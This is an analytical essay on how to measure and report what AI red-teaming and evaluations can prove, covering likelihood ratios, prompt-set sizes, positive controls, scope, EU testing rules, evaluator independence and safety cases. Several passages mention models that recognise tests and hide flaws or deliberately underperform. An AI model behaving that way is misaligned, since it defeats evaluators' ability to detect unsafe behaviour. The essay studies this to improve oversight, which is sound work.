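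A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. If 80 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 80 in 1,000, or 8%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea for developers who keep checking their results and stop when the number looks good enough, a practice that would make an ordinary confidence limit misleading.

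Li and colleagues tested their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of future sessions would contain a new kind. That may be a useful standard for ordinary mistakes, but they acknowledge that the method ignores how severe a failure is, and that no amount of sampling can rule out a failure that is extremely rare and extremely harmful. Attackers also behave differently from the people in those sessions, and may deliberately try to cause a failure that would occur only once in a million ordinary sessions.

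For chatbots, a capture–recapture estimate also depends on whether the teams count harmful results or methods of attack. If each team finds only the same harmful answer, but by a different method, counting results gives an estimated total of one, while counting methods gives no overlap, so the formula divides by zero.

### No harm in 520 prompts

Capture–recapture doesn't help if both teams find nothing, because there is no overlap to measure. A reader can instead use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean report if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If the prior odds are even, a ratio of 0.5 makes them 1 to 2, or a 33% chance that the system is unsafe.

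In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to fixed prompt sets. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand still has a 59% chance of passing the same test.

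| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur calculates a likelihood ratio by comparing an unsafe model with one that gives harmful answers half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.07, which lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones.

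How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean test would justify release only if it raised the odds that the model is safe to at least 100 to 1. According to Kaur, that takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

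Kaur defends such tests against people who think they are nearly worthless, arguing that above a certain rate of harm, a clean result is even stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers from the unsafe model and two or three from the safer one, so a single harmful answer also favours the safer model, though less strongly than none. Comparing rates makes sense for swearing or bad medical advice, but much less for help with a nerve agent, where one correct answer is enough to show that the model can give it. Kaur treats that as a separate question, on which one reproducible failure is strong evidence and a clean result is almost none.

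All these figures are for independent prompts, but test sets often contain many variations of the same request. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within each family have a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The 95% limit then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

The prompts also have to resemble what the model will face after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set against 9,089 questions from real users and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of those. But a model can pass all 520 AdvBench prompts and still fail often on a kind of attack that none of them represents.

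### When a whole campaign is one trial

Kaur counts a human tester's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 520 prompts, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones and a bad idea at the start may waste most of the campaign. A second trial requires a different tester who starts again knowing nothing about the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to exaggerate the evidence by counting every prompt as an independent trial.

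One trial can still be worth a lot. If q₁ is the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against a safe one, the likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In one of Kaur's made-up examples, testers succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single clean campaign is then 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%.

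If testers succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of system, the ratio is 1 and a clean campaign provides no evidence. Testers can succeed against a safe system if the judge is too quick to call an answer harmful, or if the system has a flaw that its developer has good reason to accept. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the testers' later failure is informative. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, the ratio is 0.67, so even five independent clean campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one campaign in the first example.

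The length of a campaign also affects q₁ and q₀. Suppose an expert needs an average of 10 hours to jailbreak an unsafe chatbot and 200 hours to jailbreak an acceptable one. If success comes at a constant rate, a clean two-hour campaign has a ratio of 0.83, which lowers the chance that the chatbot is unsafe from 50% to 45%. A clean 20-hour campaign has a ratio of 0.15, which lowers the chance from 50% to 13%.

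### Positive controls

The obvious way to measure q₁ is with a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. Medical laboratories similarly run a sample known to contain a virus through their test. If the test misses the virus, its negative results are unreliable. An AI developer could give testers a model it knows can provide dangerous help, without telling them, and count how many teams discover this. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

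Security testers have used the same idea. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes research in which people plant flaws in software to measure how often testers find them. It also describes a cheaper method, in which one team finds real flaws, the company leaves them unfixed, and another team tests the same software. The share of those flaws that the second team finds measures its skill.

The blog post's test of seven freelancers on a login form with two planted flaws was a very small positive control. Five of the seven found neither flaw. If that is typical and they never raise false alarms, a clean report from one of them has a likelihood ratio of 5/7, or 0.71. A client who started from even odds would still put the chance of a serious flaw at 42%. Testing of Anthropic's classifiers provided an accidental control. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, and outside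 experts then found some. This proved that the programme could miss a universal jailbreak, but a single case can't show how often it would.

A useful control takes many campaigns. If all ten teams find the flaw, the result gives 95% confidence only that at least 74% of such teams would find it, so the ratio for a clean campaign could be as high as 0.26. A developer would be paying for ten campaigns to interpret one, and may well prefer to spend the money on testing the real product.

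The planted flaw also has to be about as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose testers find planted flaws 90% of the time and real ones 30% of the time, with no false alarms. The control would then give a ratio of 0.1 for a clean campaign, but the correct ratio is 0.7.

Measuring q₀ is even harder, because it requires a system known to be safe. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so it hasn't seen how its testers do against a secure one. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value of q₀ when nobody can measure it. If that value is too high, the clean campaign will look less informative than it is, which is safer than making it look more informative.

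### Scope and skill together

A clean report can come from a safe system, from testers who weren't good enough to find the flaw, or from a scope that excluded it. To see how much each matters, suppose an unsafe system has one serious flaw. If the flaw is in scope, strong teams find it 90% of the time and weak teams find it 10% of the time. Half of all teams are strong and half are weak, and the client can't tell which kind it has hired. There are no false alarms, so a safe system always gets a clean report.

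If the flaw is in scope, one campaign misses it with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9, or 0.5. This is also the likelihood ratio of a clean report for a flawed system versus a safe one, because a safe system always gets a clean report.

The client might then ask the same team to start again. A strong team misses the flaw twice with probability 0.01 and a weak team with probability 0.81, so the ratio after two clean campaigns is the average, 0.41. The two campaigns are not independent because, if the system is unsafe, the first clean report makes it 90% likely that the team is weak, and a weak team will probably miss the flaw again. If the client instead hires a second team at random, the ratio after two clean campaigns is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

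Now suppose only 60% of serious flaws are in scope. There is then a 40% chance that the flaw is out of scope and no team could have found it, so each ratio becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × the old ratio. The table also shows the chance that the system is unsafe after a clean report, assuming even odds beforehand.

| Clean campaigns | Ratio, all flaws in scope | Chance unsafe | Ratio, 60% in scope | Chance unsafe |
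|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 33% | 0.70 | 41% |
| Two by the same team | 0.41 | 29% | 0.65 | 39% |
| Two by independent teams | 0.25 | 20% | 0.55 | 35% |
| Five by the same team | 0.30 | 23% | 0.58 | 37% |
| Five by independent teams | 0.03 | 3% | 0.42 | 30% |
| Any number of independent teams | approaches 0 | approaches 0% | never below 0.40 | never below 29% |

Clean reports from two independent teams provide more evidence than clean reports from five campaigns by one team, whatever the scope. But with 60% of serious flaws in scope, clean reports from even a thousand teams would leave a 29% chance that the system is unsafe. The client would do better to widen the scope than to add teams. If 90% of serious flaws were in scope, a clean report from a single campaign would have a ratio of 0.55, the same as clean reports from two independent teams with the narrower scope.

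The limit of 0.4 depends on the assumption that an unsafe system has only one serious flaw. If it has two, and each independently has a 60% chance of being in scope, the chance that both are out of scope is only 16%. But serious flaws may well occur together. If the rules exclude a contractor's badly defended network, for example, they may exclude all of its flaws at once, and the limit is still 0.4.

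The ratio measures only how much the report should change someone's mind, so the conclusion also depends on their starting estimate. With a ratio of 0.4, someone who thought the system was 90% likely to be unsafe would still put the chance at 78%, while someone who started at 5% would end at about 2%.

### When the inputs are guesses

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the inputs. A company can't say what share of its serious flaws are in scope without knowing what flaws it has, and very few organisations have measured how often their testers succeed. Kaur's success rates for campaigns are illustrations, and the 60%, 90% and 10% in the worked example are invented too. A ratio of 0.55 could make a guess look more precise than it is.

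It is often more useful to start with the claimed result and work out how much the tests must have covered. Suppose a company says that a clean report has reduced the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 5%. For that to be true, a clean report must be about 0.05 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one. Even if the testers never miss anything in scope, at least 95% of serious flaws would have to be in scope, assuming an unsafe system has only one. The company may not know the true share, but it would have trouble defending 95% if it kept the testers away from its document store and search engine.

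A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Kaur cites earlier research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. The Anthropic research model also distinguished between an exercise and the outside world, but it behaved better outside the exercise, stopping once it concluded that its target was real.

A positive control may not reveal this problem. Suppose testers succeed 90% of the time against an older model that never notices tests. A newer model has the same flaw, but it recognises half of all campaigns and hides the flaw during those. The testers' real success rate against it is 45%, so with no false alarms, a clean campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.55, not the 0.1 estimated from the control. Using more independent teams can make up for this if the model recognises only some of them. Extra teams add nothing if it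 recognises them all or if the flaw is out of scope.

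## How to design and report an exercise whose limits are visible

Test organisers can record what the testers could attack, how long they worked and what they tried without success, even though nobody can calculate exactly how much of the system the test covered. Penetration testers and their clients were arguing about such records ten years ago, and EU law now makes some of them compulsory for large financial firms.

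### Complaints about scoping and reporting

In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) interviewed 54 people in the British penetration-testing industry, drawn from testers, clients, and the bodies that set requirements for both. They worked with the British Standards Institution to find out whether the industry needed a standard. They concluded that the main problems came before and after the testing, so standards would be more useful there than for the testing itself.

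The first problem was that firms used the term "penetration test" for different services. Some sold automated scans under that name, while others judged whether an attack seemed feasible without exploiting the flaws they found. Eighteen testers and five clients supported standard definitions, so that a client comparing two quotes would know whether both firms were offering the same service.

Scope was more contentious. Several clients of CHECK, a British government testing scheme, said that other organisations deliberately narrowed their tests because the scheme punished bad results. Two testing firms had heard the same. One client wanted a broad scope, but that would have turned up more flaws and made the organisation look worse than its peers. This is hearsay about other people's motives, though it fits what Michel described in American compliance testing. It also suggests a simple remedy,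 which is for regulators to punish organisations for failing to fix flaws rather than for finding them. Organisations would then have less reason to limit what testers examine.

Clients' opinions of the reports they received ranged from "very impressed" to "atrocious". Smaller clients were generally happier than large ones, perhaps because large ones employed people who could tell what was missing. Only nine testers, from seven firms, said their reports included a proof of concept, such as a single command that demonstrates the flaw. Without a command they can run to check their own repairs, most clients have to pay for a retest, and one tester called the omission a "business decision".

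Testers strongly opposed a compulsory system for scoring flaws because they believed clients were paying for their judgement. Some accepted a compromise in which each report would also include the unmodified score from a common public system. AI red teams could similarly publish the verdicts of one widely available judge alongside their own.

The study's conclusion partly reflects its design. Knowles and colleagues knew that testers were hostile to standards for technical work, so they concentrated on the other stages. Clients could also complain about a bad report much more easily than about a flaw nobody had found. In the later experiments with ten and forty penetration testers, those given identical instructions found very different flaws, so the testing stage also varies widely. Better scoping and reporting would help clients see that variation but would not remove it.

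### What EU law requires of large financial firms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding rules for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate specific real attackers against a firm's live systems. The rules apply to the largest banks, insurers, payment companies and exchanges, unless the authorities decide that a test isn't justified. Only a small group at the firm knows about the test, so that the firm's defenders behave as they normally would. A public authority appoints its own managers to follow the exercise throughout.

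The firm first lists all its critical or important functions, such as processing payments. It has to explain why it leaves each excluded function out of the test, and both its management body and the authority must approve the document. An ordinary scope lists only what testers may attack, so readers have to notice what is missing. The firm could still call a function unimportant and leave it off the list, but the authority would have to approve the list without it.

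Active testing must last at least 12 weeks. Before that, specialists typically spend about four weeks researching who might attack the firm and how. The Commission based the 12 weeks on experience with TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for such tests. It cited no comparison with shorter tests, so the regulation doesn't show how many more flaws testers find in 12 weeks than in six.

The minimum also doesn't set the amount of work. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each, but the regulation doesn't set their hours. Over 12 weeks, three people would spend about 1,440 hours on the test if they worked full-time and 288 if they worked one day a week. The authority's final attestation would list both tests as 84 days long.

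The experience requirements, which include five references from earlier jobs, should keep out the obviously unqualified. They probably won't identify the best team, because experience and certificates predicted results poorly among competent testers. In exceptional circumstances, a firm that can't find a qualified team may hire a less qualified one if it records how it will deal with the extra risk.

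The regulation sensibly lets the firm give stuck testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can go on to the next stage of the attack. In the forty-person experiment, 17 of the 20 testers without a language model never got past the firewall. With a leg-up, those 17 could have spent their remaining time on the machines behind it. The testers must list every leg-up in their report, so readers are unlikely to mistake the result for an unaided break-in.

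The report must also cover the attacks that failed and the targets the testers didn't reach, so that a bank that gets a report with few findings can see whether the testers tried many routes or only a few. The attestation gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, and any of those functions the testers didn't reach. Listing the missed functions would reveal whether a test shrank after it was approved, as cyber tests of the US missile defence system did.

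These tests are expensive, and the Commission warns that attacks on live systems can crash them or destroy data. It wants authorities to reserve the tests for firms where they are justified. The rules also leave some biases unaddressed. They don't require a second independent team or a positive control, so a bank with a clean report still doesn't know how often the same testers would have found a planted flaw.

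### What reduces each bias in AI red-teaming, and at what cost

| Source of bias | What reduces it | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A reason for every exclusion; deeper access | Security risks and legal work | Harms that nobody thought to list |
| Time | A minimum duration; several rounds; leg-ups | Expert hours and a later release | Attacks that take longer than the test |
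| Skill | Independent teams; rotation; positive controls | Paying for many discoveries twice | Skills that no available team has |
| Scoring | Criteria fixed in advance; a second judge | Little for a model, more for experts | Disagreement about what counts as harm |

#### Scope

An AI developer could write a list of exclusions like the EU's, but it would be harder. A bank knows that it processes payments, while nobody has a complete list of the harms a chatbot might do. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, suggest starting with what the system can do and where people will use it. They work at Microsoft, whose red team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. A model that summarises patient records could do more damage than the same model helping with short stories, so leaving out medical harms needs a stronger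 justification in the first case.

Some exclusions are easy to justify. Small models often can't understand base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, so hiding malicious instructions in base64 would waste the testers' time. If the developer writes down this reason, readers can object to the exclusion when a larger model that does understand base64 replaces the small one.

Publishing a list of exclusions takes little effort, but attackers can use it to find what nobody has tested. The EU rules let the authority ask for reports that leave out sensitive information. An AI developer could likewise give a regulator the full list and the public a shorter one, as long as it tells the public that some exclusions have been left out.

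Giving evaluators deeper access takes more resources. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are secretly working against their developers, warns that the commitment may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests protecting company secrets with measures like company-managed laptops, activity logs and restrictions on copying. It also warns that evaluators could become less independent if the developer has too much control over their notes.

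#### Time

A longer test finds more of the hard flaws, but the results also depend on how the organiser divides the time. Suppose two teams each spend 20 hours on the chatbot with ten easy flaws and twenty hard ones. Each finds about 12 flaws, but about ten of them are the same. If the second team had read the first team's report, it could have looked for others. But the organiser could then no longer use the overlap between the reports to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. One compromise is to keep the teams apart for the first few days and then let them share their findings.

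Leg-ups would be easy to adapt to AI. If testers can't get a request past a chatbot's filter within a week, the developer could switch the filter off and let them attack the model behind it. The report would then give two results, one for the whole system and one for the model alone.

#### Skill

The most direct protection against a weak red team is a second team, especially one with different tools and instructions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September 2026 letter signed by more than a hundred researchers and others, calls on companies to let in several evaluation organisations and publish where their conclusions differ. It also asks for a range of expertise. If a developer merges two teams' reports into one, it hides their disagreements, which are the best available evidence of how much each team missed.

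Rotation replaces some or all of the testers from one exercise to the next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends it to reduce familiarity bias and the risk that evaluators become too close to the company. The EU rules include a mild version, since a financial firm may use its own staff for some tests but must hire outsiders at least every third time. But new testers have to learn the company's policies and safeguards, which OpenAI's returning testers already knew. Replacing one of two teams each time would keep some of that knowledge.

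A positive control mostly requires testers' time, since developers already build suitable models. A company that can run only one control should probably use it on the kind of harm that would be most dangerous to miss.

#### Scoring

A second judge is by far the cheapest remedy if that judge is a model. Replacing the built-in judges in the *When Scanners Lie* experiment added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Human experts cost more, so they will usually check only a sample of the answers.

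A simple random sample is often a poor choice for checking a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge has assessed 10,000 answers and flagged 200 as harmful. A random sample of 200 would include only about four of the flagged answers, too few to show how many are false alarms. Checking all the flagged answers and a separate sample of the others is better. Even then, if 1% of the unflagged answers are harmful, a sample of 200 of them has a 13% chance of containing no harmful answers.

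Organisers should also set the criteria before they see any answers. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the success rate can decide afterwards that an answer wasn't detailed enough to count. A stricter definition may be reasonable, but readers can trust it more if the developer chose it before knowing whom it would help.

Rescoring can't make up for a weak test. Kaur notes that relabelling or combining results afterwards can't raise the maximum evidence the test can provide. For example, if nobody asked the chatbot anything in Tamil, even excellent judges can't tell from the results how it answers in Tamil.

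### What the rules for AI require

The binding laws on AI are much less specific than the rules for banks. Apollo Research (2026) lists the provisions on evaluating powerful models, including Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and California's Senate Bill 53, which covers assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a minimum length for outside red-teaming or a minimum level of experience for the testers.

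The EU also has a Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not make clear what that means in practice. Fortune (2026) reported that some people read the Act and the Code as implying that something like independent auditors is needed. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have, and presented the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

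A report by the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cited an earlier proposal that standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing AI models before release. The minimum would also have applied to the time that outside researchers get with the model.

#### Voluntary standards

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test other people's AI, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce is a nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators under the standard need at least the freedom to send the model any queries they like, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control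 over their scope, methods and presentation of results.

A requirement of "sufficient time" is easier to dispute than a minimum of 12 weeks. A developer that gives evaluators ten days can claim that was sufficient, and the evaluators have a reason not to complain because they may want access to the next model. But a fixed minimum could be far too long for a small update or too short for a new kind of system. The EU solved the same problem for financial firms by requiring a duration of at least 12 weeks, in proportion to the firm and the scope.

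Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have many loopholes. They don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. They require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. In one of Bak-Coleman's invented examples, a developer offers an evaluator a lucrative job during the evaluation. AEF-1 also can't stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators.

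The loopholes about jobs seem easy to close, although a ban on recent employees would exclude some of the people who know the systems best. Future access is a harder problem because the developer owns the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen. It proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. This would remove one reason for evaluators to please the developer, but they would still need the developer to give them access to the model.

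Developers prefer to keep more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a way to confirm or supplement a company's own work "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework 25% for replication by outsiders. That developer had promised outside tests of its safeguards only if it decided they were warranted, and had not promised to let anyone repeat its evaluations.

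Control over equipment matters as well as control over the scope. In the joint tests by government AI institutes that Adan and colleagues looked at, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Kenyan researchers could therefore contribute knowledge that the other teams lacked, but they may not have been able to follow up a strange answer themselves, as members of a red team would.

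#### Guidance from governments

The main international guidance from 2026 is the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. According to the Australian Department of Industry's page *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance covers repeatable tests whose individual items are scored without direct human judgement. It may help with fixed prompt sets, but it does not cover a person trying one idea after another for 30 hours. UK AISI (2026) described the document as the network's first best-practice guidance, so later documents may cover human red teams.

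In the United States, NIST has outlined a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI, which it plans to hand over to the international standards bodies. The draft is supposed to help organisations choose an approach, but NIST doesn't expect it to prescribe particular methods because they are changing so fast. That is a fair reason not to specify which attacks to try, but a weaker reason not to ask for the number of hours spent testing, since that measure will keep its meaning as methods change.

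### What system cards disclose

OpenAI's safety documents from the second half of 2026 contain some of the information that an EU attestation would. The GPT-5.6 system card reports when the private testers got access, what inside information AISI had, and AISI's jailbreaks as well as OpenAI's own conclusions. But it doesn't report how many private testers there were or how many hours they worked. AISI's headline result is also about cyber misuse, so it doesn't show how long a jailbreak for biological weapons would take.

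In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI draws a stronger conclusion, that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, but gives less detail about testing effort. OpenAI doesn't report expert hours, so readers can't tell whether testers tried as hard to break Astra.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can publish more. Its paper on the later versions of its classifiers gives the number of attempts, the number of serious attacks and the attack times for each version. Developers have to keep some details of an attack secret, but publishing the attack time doesn't reveal how the attack works.

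A useful disclosure could fit on one page. The following invented example is for the chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents:

| Item | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find ways for an outsider to read confidential documents |
| Version | The planned release, with all filters on |
| Left out | Planting false documents, because the storage supplier refused permission |
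| Testers | Two independent teams of three; nobody spoke Tamil; both used the same scanner |
| Effort | 240 hours over three weeks; the longest campaign took 35 hours |
| Help | Full instructions to the chatbot; filters off for the last three days |
| Scoring | Criteria fixed beforehand; experts checked every flagged answer and 200 others |
| Positive control | One of the two teams found the planted flaw |
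| Result | Four findings and 31 failed attack routes |
| Changes since | New model version, not retested |

The last row may be the most important for someone deciding whether to use the product today. The failed routes are useful too, because the next team can decide whether to retry them or look elsewhere. Microsoft's format for individual findings would fit well underneath. In it, Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system, the attacker the testers were imitating, the steps of the attack, the weakness that made it possible and the harm it could cause. The steps allow another team to reproduce the attack, and naming the attacker shows whether exploiting the flaw takes a skilled criminal or whether an ordinary user could trigger it by accident.

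### Finding flaws or supporting a safety claim

People who agree on what to report can still disagree about what the results are for. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red-teaming differs from safety benchmarking because a red team can discover new harms, while a benchmark measures harms already defined. In one operation, they persuaded a model to help with scams and connected it to speech recognition and synthesis software, creating an automated system that could talk a victim into a scam. A benchmark of forbidden written questions would probably not have revealed this risk.

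Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. Another of the eight lessons is that securing AI systems will never be complete. On this view, a report with no findings is mainly a reason to try something else. UK AISI thinks the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it values them as a check on companies' claims and an incentive to improve.

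It would be strange for developers to ignore the red team's results when deciding whether to release a model. Some developers include them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Apollo's proposal for embedded evaluators is similar, since developers would state their safety claims and evaluators would publicly try to verify or falsify them. A red team's job is to try to disprove such claims, which it can do without certifying anything, and the developer remains responsible for the argument.

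#### Testing one step of the argument

Anthropic's pilot risk report on sabotage is a published argument of this kind, but it leaves out people who deliberately misuse the model. For misuse, the argument is usually that because testers needed a long time to get past the safeguards, real attackers will too, and most of them will give up or get caught first. OpenAI's aim of making universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort relies on the same reasoning.

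In Anthropic's published results, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of its classifiers and found one high-risk attack. If testers find these attacks at a constant rate, that result is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per attack (95% confidence interval). At the low end, eight people working full-time would expect to find one in about a week. A developer using this result in a safety case should cite the low end rather than 1,700 hours, because it is trying to show that attackers won't succeed.

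The next assumption is that real attackers are no better than the testers. It had already failed for an earlier version of the classifiers, when outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the paid testers had missed. A safety case for that version based only on the paid programme would have been wrong, even if its statistics were flawless.

Kaur warns that clean results from different kinds of evidence don't each add support to a safety case if the model has one strategy for all of them, such as behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every test and hide the flaw. Then even a thousand clean results can't reduce the likelihood ratio below 0.3, and someone who started at even odds should still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 23% or more. Apollo also argues that test awareness undermines the assessments that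 the AI Act and the California law require.

For very rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger prompt sets. Testing can't easily distinguish a very low rate of dangerous answers from a rate half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts that draw no dangerous answers can't halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower one. A developer might instead show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, which red-teamers can test by attacking a version without filters.

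A safety case would also be easier to test if the developer wrote down in advance which result would make it withdraw its claim. For example, it could promise to stop relying on its safeguards if any expert found a universal jailbreak in less than 100 hours. AISI's results for GPT-5.6, where jailbreaks often took only hours, would have met that condition. The developer could reply that AISI had inside information that criminals lack, but it would have to include that exception in the promise before testing started.
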